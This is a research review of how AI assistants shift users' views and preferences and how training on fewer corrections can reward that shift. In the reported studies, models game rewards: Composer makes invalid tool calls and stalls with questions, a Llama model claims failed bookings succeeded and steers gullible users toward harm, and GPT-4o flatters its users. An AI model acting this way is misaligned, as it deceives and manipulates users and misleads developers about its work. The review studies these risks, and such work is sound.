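It is less certain whether attitudes shifted among people who rejected every suggestion. In the first experiment, about 30% of the participants with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested words. Dolan reports that even their attitudes shifted, but the article quotes Williams-Ceci as saying that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, which could refer to the average for the whole group. An average shift of 0.45 points could mean that everyone moved by 0.45, or that the 70% who accepted something moved by 0.64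 and the others didn't move at all. This matters to a developer because, in the first case, even a user who rejects everything might be drifting toward the assistant.

Williams-Ceci suggests three explanations for the shift. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written, infer their opinion from what they wrote, or recall the AI's arguments more easily because they have just worked with them. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish among these explanations. How long the shift lasts would depend on which is right, since arguments that are only fresh in memory may fade within days.

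### Changes in judgment

Unlike opinions about testing, the tasks in Glickman and Sharot (2024), *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, had correct answers. This let the researchers measure people's own judgment separately from their willingness to go along with an AI. In the first experiment, people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The AI had learned from earlier participants, who answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and it amplified this slight bias, answering "more sad" 65% of the time.

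In each round, participants gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. The first answer is the important measure because the AI's answer for those faces could not have influenced it. Before working with the AI, participants answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they gave that as their first answer 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% of the time by the last block.

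The researchers repeated the experiment with other sources of advice and with false labels, using 50 people for each version.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | First answers of "more sad", first to last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 17% |
| Another person | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 32% |
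| Another person | Another person | No significant rise (average 51.5%) | 11% |

People picked up more of the bias when the answers came from the AI, partly because the AI's answers were more biased. Participants also gave way to a disagreeing human about three times as often when they thought that person was an AI.

In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were traveling to the right, again answering before they saw the algorithm's estimate. One algorithm overstated the figure by about 25 points on average. When people worked with it for 30 rounds, their own overestimates rose from 0.6 points to 2.7, an increase equal to about 8% of the algorithm's error. In a follow-up with 50 people and five times as many rounds, the average overestimate was 5.0 points. Another algorithm was always right, and people's average error while working with it fell from 15.0 points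 to 13.5. Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two algorithms influenced people equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

Such carried-over changes can therefore be good or bad for the user. Someone who learns from an accurate assistant will disagree with it less, and so will someone who absorbs a biased assistant's errors. In both cases, the number of logged disagreements would fall even though the algorithm had not changed.

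Ordinary AI products can have a similar effect. In a further experiment with 100 people, Glickman and Sharot used images of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. Participants who saw these images became more inclined to pick a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager. Those who instead saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

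### How suggestions steer a writer

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer an explanation of how autocomplete influences writers. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, and showed each of them a replay of the session. They also analyzed logs from 1,291 people in the 2023 experiment, 462 of whom had written without an assistant.

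The researchers describe three stages. First, a suggestion captures the writer's attention. Suggestions appeared after about two seconds without typing, often while people were working out what to say next. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant said. Second, the writer decides whether to include the suggestion, usually by asking whether they could agree with it, not whether it was what they had wanted to say. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Third, the writer makes the text personal by rewording it or adding an example from their own life.

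Participants could easily feel in control because they knew they could reject or rewrite any suggestion. But they didn't control which ideas the assistant suggested, and they seldom noticed that this selection was shaping the text.

People also sometimes edit a suggestion without resisting its idea. One participant deleted the word "overall" from a suggestion that social media is, overall, good for society. Another described an edited passage as the same ideas in different words. A log would record such edits as corrections, although the assistant's idea stayed in the text. People who disagreed with a suggestion sometimes wrote a counterargument, so they could reject the suggestion and still write about its topic.

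The logs fit this account. On average, people accepted AI suggestions for about 31% of their text but finished only about 7.5% faster than people who wrote alone, presumably because they spent time reading suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97, and the odds that it appeared in the parts people typed themselves by 1.65. If 20% of writers would otherwise have raised a topic in their own words, the second effect would raise that share to about 29%.

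These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence. Its suggestions continued what the writer had already typed, so someone who had begun to write about loneliness was likely to see suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and those with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections and keeping in touch with friends and family. Bhat and colleagues say their work is not strictly causal, and they haven't tested whether the three stages cause the change in people's opinions.

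### From these experiments to a personalized assistant

The strongest evidence that AI suggestions change attitudes comes from experiments with models that researchers biased on purpose. Knowing the direction of the bias in advance makes a shift easier to detect, but these experiments don't measure how far a commercial assistant moves its users. Most of the evidence from ordinary models is about what people write. The Stable Diffusion experiment is an exception, though its participants only looked at images and did not work with an assistant.

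Most of these studies also lasted a single session. Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded initial opinions weeks in advance but measured the new ones right after the writing task. A brief shift in opinion could affect what a user corrects that afternoon, but only a lasting one could explain a correction rate that stays low for months. Studies that follow people for days or longer are better suited to testing whether the shift lasts.

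Few of the experiments measured corrections, and none tracked them long enough to show a correction rate falling because people had changed. Röttger and colleagues recorded edits to three paragraphs per person, and Agarwal and colleagues recorded changes to accepted suggestions in four short tasks. The stakes were also low, and people may edit more carefully when a paragraph goes out under their name to someone they know. A user whose views have moved toward the assistant's will plausibly correct it less, but these studies provide much stronger evidence for the shift in views than for the resulting drop in corrections.

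Opinions on public issues may also predict working habits poorly. Someone may care little about fracking but a great deal about how a report should sound, or the reverse.

Finally, the assistants in these experiments did not learn about their users, and people may respond differently to one that does. Even so, some participants came to trust the assistant within a single session. Two of the participants interviewed by Bhat and colleagues read the suggestions carefully at first, but after agreeing with several, they began pressing Tab before reading to the end of the sentence.

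## Whether people change over weeks and months of use

Researchers have studied whether changes in users last or build up by inviting the same people back day after day and by tracking individuals in the logs of real products. Their results differ, largely because they measured different things.

### Five days with an assistant that remembers nothing

The most useful of these studies for a developer is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026), a trial by researchers at Google DeepMind. In the trial, 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three assistants. The no-memory assistant kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory-based assistant read a summary of the person's earlier sessions, which the researchers updated every night. The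 survey-based assistant read a model-written description of the person, based on a long questionnaire about personality, values, work and recent life events. Participants rated both personalized assistants as clearly more tailored to them than the no-memory assistant.

After each session, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today" on a seven-point scale. This measure, which the researchers call advice uptake, rose in all three groups. The table shows Akbulut and colleagues' fitted trend lines in points on that scale, with the no-memory group's level on day 1 set to zero.

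| Assistant | Day 1 | Day 5 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Memory-based | −0.34 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Survey-based | −0.39 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

Advice uptake rose by 0.40 points among people using the memory-based assistant and by 0.32 points among people whose assistant started from scratch every morning, a difference well within sampling error. A developer who had offered only the memory-based assistant would have seen uptake rise as the memory filled up, and would naturally have credited the memory.

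The survey-based assistant also learned nothing between sessions, because its description of the user was complete on day 1 and never changed. Yet uptake rose fastest in this group, although the difference from the no-memory group is only just significant (*p* = 0.046). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people were put off at first by an assistant that seemed to know them, then got used to it. Uptake also started low with the memory-based assistant, when it had nothing to remember yet. The researchers think this may be because both personalized assistants received extra instructions on how to personalize.

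While uptake rose, participants' ratings of how appropriately the assistant behaved stayed flat in every group. Users of the no-memory assistant became more willing to accept its advice, although it could not learn about them. The trial therefore comes close to showing directly that an acceptance measure can rise without personalization.

### What else could explain the rise

The flat rating is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may have taken the question, "How appropriate was the behavior of the AI chatbot you interacted with?", to be about manners rather than the quality of the advice. Ratings of usefulness and competence did rise, at about the same pace in all three groups. In the no-memory group, either people's impression of the assistant improved or they got better conversations out of it. Better conversations are possible because people told all three assistants more about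 themselves as the days went by, and someone who explains their situation more fully may get better advice from the same assistant.

The order of the topics could also have contributed. On day 1, participants sketched their ideal relationship, and on day 5 they planned a difficult conversation they needed to have. It is easier to agree that you would act on advice when the day's task is to plan an action. All participants seem to have received the topics in the same order, so a straight trend line can't separate growing trust from the effect of a more practical final topic.

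Advice uptake was also based on what participants said they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they followed the advice. The researchers tested behavior only once, on the last day, when participants listed uses for a paperclip and could copy an AI's suggestions, half of which were impossible. The three groups accepted similar numbers of impossible suggestions. A single test can't show whether anyone's reliance had grown.

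Finally, the trial had no group without an AI. People who spent five days writing about their relationships in a diary might also have become more ready to act. The missing comparison matters most for the wider changes the researchers observed. By the end, participants found it more acceptable to seek advice and care from AI and to tell it intimate things, and those who used the no-memory or memory-based assistant felt less comfortable asking other people for advice.

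Dropout can't explain the rise, because the analysis includes only people who completed all five sessions. About 10% of those who finished the first session dropped out later.

These objections cast doubt on the claim that people came to trust the assistant more, but they don't show that rising acceptance proves the assistant learned. More practical topics and fuller explanations from users would also raise acceptance, even if the assistant learned nothing. The rise was modest, at about a third of the usual day-to-day variation in one person's answers.

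### Longer studies of assistants that also change

Over longer periods, the assistant usually changes along with the user, which makes the causes harder to separate. *PAIR* (2026) describes a two-week study of a conversational agent that responds to users' emotions and carries context between sessions. People's messages became about 4% shorter per day, a pace that would nearly halve their length over the study, while ratings of the agent's helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Some participants had learned to say more in fewer words, but one shared less because the advice had become repetitive. Another said she couldn't separate the system's improvement from her own.

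*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people for up to seven months as they reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't simply growing more lenient toward everyone.

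Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation: reviewers looked less closely after many uneventful reviews. Between the first and last tenth of reviews, comments on specific lines fell by 22%, and the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. However, better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find fewer problems also approve more and comment less. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality.

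The study gives two further arguments that the reviewers changed. First, people who reviewed several agents' work became more approving of three of them by similar amounts (8.7 to 9.8 percentage points), whereas improvements in the code would probably have differed from agent to agent. This comparison uses only 75 reviewer-agent pairs. Second, approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, but the two rise together for any one person, so their effects are hard to separate. The study provides good evidence that individuals' acceptance of AI work rises over months, but only suggestive evidence that changes in the reviewers caused the rise.

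### New users instead of changed ones

The best evidence that people mostly stay the same comes from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) analyzed the complete conversations of 11,905 people between April and September 2024. They left out anyone who had used the chatbot in the previous three months, so they could follow people from roughly their first conversation. For comparison, they also sampled about 1,000 random conversations from each day to track how overall use was changing.

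Individual users changed little. Between the first and last quarters of their active days, their sentences grew 6–10% longer, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 0–2%. The corresponding trends in the random daily conversations were about three times larger, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times larger. People who became heavy users already wrote differently in their early conversations.

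Newcomers account for the gap between the individual and overall trends. Hicke and Tomlinson took people who used the chatbot on only one to four days and grouped them by when they had joined. The later groups differed from the earlier ones in the same direction as the overall trend. For one measure, conversation length, the overall figure rose while conversations of moderately active users became shorter, so a developer relying on the overall figure would have been wrong about even the direction of individual change.

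A correction rate can fall in the same way. Suppose users who join in January always correct 50% of outputs, and users who join in June always correct 30%. Once the June group makes up half of all use, the overall correction rate has dropped from 50% to 40%, although neither the assistant nor any user has changed. Departures can cause a similar drop, but no one has left in this example, so a developer who tracks only cancellations would miss the change in the mix of users.

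The study's measures were too coarse to rule out the kind of change that matters most for corrections. Hicke and Tomlinson recorded how much people wrote, the type and subject of their tasks, and whether they completed them. These measures don't show what length or tone people wanted in a reply, how closely they read it or what they would let pass. The completion measure was especially rough. Two people who labeled a sample of conversations agreed only 62% of the time, and the model that labeled the rest often marked a conversation as incomplete because the user had no definite task.

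Averages can also hide movement toward the model default. If half of the users want longer reports than the assistant writes by default, half want shorter ones, and all of them drift toward the default, the average preference can stay the same. Comparing averages would then miss the drift. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that people may have changed in different directions. Their data do show one kind of narrowing, in that users brought roughly 10–30% fewer kinds of tasks and subjects over time. A user who settles into a few familiar uses will probably make fewer corrections, whatever the assistant does.

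### Whether users become more alike

If people drift toward a shared default, they should become more alike. Two groups of researchers have looked for this in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for permission to publish the chats.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied how 7,955 users phrased the opening request of each conversation. They separated the task from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you". The users kept bringing new kinds of tasks, but most settled on two to four ways of asking within about five conversations. Among users who wrote "please" in their first five conversations, 29% of later requests contained it, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Much of that difference must reflect how polite people are anyway, but the link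 between early and later wording was still strong in a statistical model that allowed for personal habits.

Each user's wording grew more like their own earlier wording but not more like other users'. This is evidence against a drift toward one common way of writing to a chatbot. It also suggests that people adapt quickly and then stop. The switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 prompted users to experiment again, so a major release can restart this adaptation just when a developer wants to measure the release's effect.

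Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked at ideas instead of wording. They propose that models learn people's beliefs from training data and repeat them to users, whose reinforced beliefs then enter the next round of training. Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 people who all estimate the same unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. People don't realize that the AI's answer already contains their own view, so they count their own evidence twice. If

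(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the loop feeds itself, and everyone becomes confident in a wrong answer. Below that threshold, beliefs converge to the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough, although Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to the view of a larger crowd.

To test the idea on real conversations, the researchers arranged the concepts in WildChat messages into a tree, from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion. If models trained on newer human data narrow people's thinking, diversity should start to fall faster whenever a new version replaces an old one. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes for which they had data. Over the long run, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in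 those with GPT-3.5.

Diversity across the whole collection could turn downward after an update because different people came to the site, so Qiu and colleagues also tested for changes within the most active 1% of users. All six versions of this test pointed toward less diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (*p* = 0.07). They describe their evidence as preliminary. Even a solid result would show only a change in the subjects people raise, and someone can write about fewer moral questions without changing their mind on any of them.

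WildChat users are also atypical. Hicke and Tomlinson, who analyzed a larger release of the collection alongside the Copilot data, found its users extremely unusual, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as free of self-selection. Even occasional WildChat users had the mix of programming and creative writing typical of Copilot's heaviest users, and many conversations came from automated programs. (Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated.) Researchers also have to tell WildChat users apart by scrambled internet addresses, so they may mistakenly count two people as one or one person as two. These errors are a particular problem for any claim about how an individual changed.

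### Eight weeks of covert argument

An experiment can show what would have happened without the chatbot's influence, which logs can't. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the features of a commercial one and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided the participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

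The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. They shifted support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. Weekly surveys over the eight weeks showed no sign of a gradual build-up.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opening to make its argument. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to make the subject more likely. When it did come up, the sentences about it typically totaled only 54 words. But rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. After adjusting for who received an argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still far below the 0.36 of the open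 conversation. The third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as the bottom third, but their views shifted no further.

A smaller experiment during the first four weeks shows that some shifts in opinion last. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favorable view of it to half of them and a balanced view to the other half. The favorable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Chatbots can therefore change people's opinions for weeks when the conversation is about the subject, but passing remarks in other conversations have little effect.

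This result is reassuring about hidden political persuasion but less informative about ordinary drift, because all three groups used the same chatbot for three months. Any change caused by normal use would have affected every group, so it would not show up in a comparison between them. Over the first four weeks, before the covert arguments began, average trust in the unmodified chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, and ratings of the experience rose from 3.75 to 3.90. Normal use may have caused these increases, but the chatbot had also imported some participants' preferences from their previous assistants, so better service may explain part of them.

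People who received the covert arguments were also somewhat more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased, and less willing to keep using it. In a commercial product, some of them would have left, and their objections would no longer have appeared in the log.

### What moves with use and what resists

People's reliance on an assistant changes most easily. Within days, people report being more willing to act on its advice, and over months, reviewers approve more of what AI agents submit. Users' wording also changes, but mainly during the first few conversations. Both changes can reduce corrections even if what people want from the assistant stays the same.

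Political opinions and broad habits of use seem to change little, at least when the influence is occasional and the measures are averages. Preferences about style may be less stable, because users are exposed to the influence far more often. The covert chatbot raised basic income in about one conversation in thirty, whereas an assistant that writes formally by default shows the user that style in every draft. People also tend to have less practice defending their views on sentence length than their views on government payments.

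There is little direct evidence on style. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy LLM users were no less satisfied with their essays, although they found them less in their own voice. That looks more like tolerance than a new preference, and the experiment covered only a single session. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists multi-week trials as examples, but these measured outcomes such as loneliness, emotional dependence and feelings of closeness. None of the long studies described here surveyed people at the beginning and again months later about what kind of report they would want if getting it took no effort.

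If corrections fall during a user's first week, the user is more likely to have grown to trust the assistant and settled on a way to word requests than to have changed taste. If corrections keep falling for months across a product that is gaining users, newcomers are a likely cause, and the developer can check this by tracking each month's new users separately.

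## How optimizing for fewer corrections can reward preference shaping

A developer who only monitors the correction rate may misjudge why it fell. Training assistants to lower the rate, or keeping whichever version has the lowest one, also favors any behavior that makes corrections rarer, including changing what users want. Developers can reward such changes without intending to, whether by training on user feedback, choosing between product versions, or using a memory system that treats a lack of correction as approval.

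### Training on user feedback

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. Suppose an accepted draft earns 1 and a corrected draft earns 0. The training algorithm receives only that number, so the update is the same whether the user accepted the draft because it fit, because they were in a hurry, or because earlier drafts had changed their taste.

Cursor's Composer, which learns from its users' reactions, shows how readily a model finds ways to avoid a bad reward. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader, so Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code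 it had not written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues see real users as a safeguard. People trying to get work done object when a model cheats, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This argument is good for a model that dodges work but weaker for preference shaping, because a user whose wishes have changed has nothing to report.

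In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The second tactic is preference shaping on a small scale, since a user who no longer wants a ticket won't complain about not getting one.

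In another setting, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. Their experiments show that models can learn such behavior when feedback rewards it, but not how often real feedback does.

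However, feedback from a few users may be enough. In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in users who would reward it, even when they were only 2% of all users. It recognized them from hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and behaved properly with almost everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly have changed. Mixing in safety training had little effect on the harmful behavior but improved scores on safety tests. Having another LLM remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

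Williams and colleagues also had the trained models write out their reasoning in a hidden scratchpad. Some of this reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but most of it justified whatever the training had rewarded. A model can therefore acquire the behavior without first planning to influence anyone. El and Zou (2025) later reported in *Moloch's Bargain* that misalignment also emerges when LLMs compete for audiences.

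### Choosing between versions

A company can reward preference shaping even if it never trains on feedback. When it tests different versions of an assistant on live users, the results can favor the version that makes its users' preferences easier to match, as in the earlier example of the two camps of users. This can happen through accidental differences between versions, even if nobody designed one to shape preferences.

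*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a simple task. In each round, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for that round alone is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes easier to predict in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and reduces the expected error in the next.

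Programs trained in the ordinary way almost always predicted zero, because their training accounted for only the current round. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the programs often gave up accuracy now for an easier task later. Programs that made their later tasks easier scored better and were copied, even though the researchers had not changed the measure of error or instructed the programs to look ahead.

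Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news service, where seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic. Selecting among 20 recommenders by accuracy produced better predictions sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. One remedy was to rotate the programs among environments, so that when a program changed its environment, the next program benefited instead. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. It would also be awkward for a personalized assistant, because its memory is supposed to stay with one user.

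### Memory that records silence as agreement

An assistant can store its own suggestions in memory as the user's preferences. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that offers to decline all future sales pitches without asking. One user accepts, and another moves on without responding. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it for the first user and ask the second.

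The researchers built 160 scenarios of this kind and placed them in synthetic 18-session histories. They tested two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each on two language models. The agents recorded 86–100% of the unacknowledged proposals they kept in memory as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

| Agent and model | Stored proposals recorded as confirmed | Rise in ignored proposals carried out when memory was on |
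|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen | 97% | 14 points |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen | 98% | 11 points |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | 86% | 6 points |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | 100% | 4 points |

The percentages in the middle column exclude proposals that the agents didn't store, and real conversations may contain clearer signs of agreement or refusal. But in real conversations from the WildChat collection, users gave no response to 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41.3% only implicitly. Chen and colleagues found that agents treat these two cases much alike.

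Suppose the assistant offers to use its formal format from now on, and the editor is too busy to answer. The assistant's memory then lists the formal format as the editor's preference. At first only the record has changed, but every later draft will follow it, and if the editor leaves some of them uncorrected, the assistant may take that as further agreement. A developer who checks the drafts against the stored profile will find that they match closely. Meanwhile, the repeated exposure may change the editor's taste.

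An assistant whose memory treats the user as having agreed also asks fewer questions. If a developer tunes the memory to reduce interruptions and corrections, this may well look like an improvement. Chen and colleagues instead use a ledger that records who proposed an arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. The agent must check the ledger before taking a consequential action. With the LangMem memory system, this reduced unauthorized actions from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek and from 44% to 8% for Qwen.

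### When changing the user earns more than serving them

Researchers often describe a system that acts repeatedly as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s′*, and the system receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). The reward function *R* never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their dynamic-reward version adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. It has two main parts:

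- *T*(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that an action leads to a new state of the world and a new state of mind
- *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the reward as judged by a person in state of mind θ.

The system's actions can therefore change the standard by which the person judges them.

Suppose the assistant writes either plain or formal reports for a month at a time. The editor initially wants plain ones, but the assistant isn't very good at plain writing, so the editor corrects 40% of its plain drafts and 60% of its formal ones. A month of formal drafts permanently changes the editor's taste. From then on, the editor corrects only 5% of formal drafts and 80% of plain ones.

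| Drafts in months 1 and 2 | Corrected in month 1 | Corrected in month 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, plain | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Plain, formal | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Formal, plain | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Formal, formal | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |

An algorithm that minimizes corrections over both months chooses formal drafts throughout. Its objective doesn't include influencing the editor. The change in taste matters to the calculation only because it affects which drafts the editor will correct next month. By the editor's original taste, formal drafts are worse in both months, so the entire reduction in corrections comes from changing that taste.

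Judged by the editor's new taste, however, formal drafts are better in both months. Carroll and colleagues call this normatively ambiguous, because no plan is best under every set of preferences the person might come to have. In their example, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 and later ones at +100, so exposing him produces a net gain whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead.

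### Short and long planning horizons

If the algorithm in the editor's example plans only one month ahead, it writes plain drafts, because their correction rate is 40%, compared with 60% for formal drafts. If it plans for a year, formal drafts bring the average correction rate down to about 10%, which makes changing the editor's preferences much more worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a person can be in one of two states of mind, and a certain action moves them permanently from the first to the second. If the long-run average reward after the move is higher than any achievable without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the move. Longer horizons also allow influence that takes many steps.

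Short horizons can also hide the later harm of influencing users. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less. A system trained only to get the next click will keep showing it, while one with a longer horizon would learn to avoid it. A developer also can't be sure that a short-sighted algorithm will stay short-sighted. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, selection among versions brought back the incentive that short-sighted training had hidden.

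In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared planning horizons in a simulation. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that suited the items they expected to see. Some preferences made users' choices more predictable, which let the recommender get more engagement. The researchers scored the chosen items by users' preferences at the time (engagement) and by their initial preferences.

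| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long horizon, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon recommender achieved 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but with items that users would not have valued at all under their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The researchers deliberately chose a setting that rewarded shifting preferences. In an earlier simulation, reported in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard learning algorithm also came to change users' preferences.

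Because all these experiments used simulated users, they show that the incentive to shape preferences exists and that ordinary algorithms can follow it, but not how strong it is for a real assistant. The best-documented failure in a real product involved flattery rather than preference shaping.

### Flattery also reduces corrections

Preference shaping reduces corrections by bringing the user's preferences closer to what the assistant already does. Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, also reduces corrections, because the assistant goes along with the user's opinions at the expense of accuracy or candor. Flattery looks the same as better fit in a log, and the difference depends on what the user wanted. Writing short reports for someone who likes them is good service, but agreeing that a bad report is good when the user wanted an honest opinion is flattery.

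On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI went with the users' reactions, then began withdrawing the update three days after its release. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

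Personalization can make flattery worse. Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study in which 38 people talked to a chatbot for two weeks and sent about 90 queries each. The researchers compared how five models behaved with and without these conversations. The conversations made four of the five more agreeable when giving personal advice, and a condensed profile of the user had the largest effect. Mirroring of users' political views increased only when the conversations revealed those views. For some models, even random text from synthetic conversations increased agreement, so part of the effect may come from conversation length alone.

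Memory can also carry flattery from one conversation into the next. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users made a questionable claim in one chat and asked neutral questions in a new one. One user insisted that throwing things away is never right and asked for a method of keeping everything. The agent saved this as a preference and later recommended the method in a decluttering guide for somebody else. Across 16 models, follow-up answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it had not.

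Some of that difference may reflect which claims the agents saved, because the researchers did not assign this at random. But a strong instruction not to save claims brought the rate back to the level of runs with no saved claim, which is evidence that the notes themselves matter. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it. Memory can therefore exaggerate a user's passing remark as well as an assistant's proposal that the user never answered.

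*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that some LLMs covertly steer their advice toward their own opinions. An assistant could flatter its user on one subject and persuade them on another, and both would reduce disagreement.

### Which changes in a user are objectionable?

Even when the assistant has clearly caused a change in the user, that change may be good. The table lists four ways the editor might end up making fewer corrections. The last column shows what the editor would choose if every option took the same effort.

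| Change | What happens | Effortless choice |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a skill | The editor learns to specify length and tone at the start. | 400 words, as before |
| Adopting a better standard | The assistant's drafts name their sources. The editor notices that readers ask fewer questions, and now wants sources in every report. | A report with sources |
| Resigned acceptance | The editor stops asking for 400 words because asking hasn't worked. | 400 words, as before |
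| Unnoticed drift | After months of long drafts, the editor thinks a proper report has 900 words. | 900 words |

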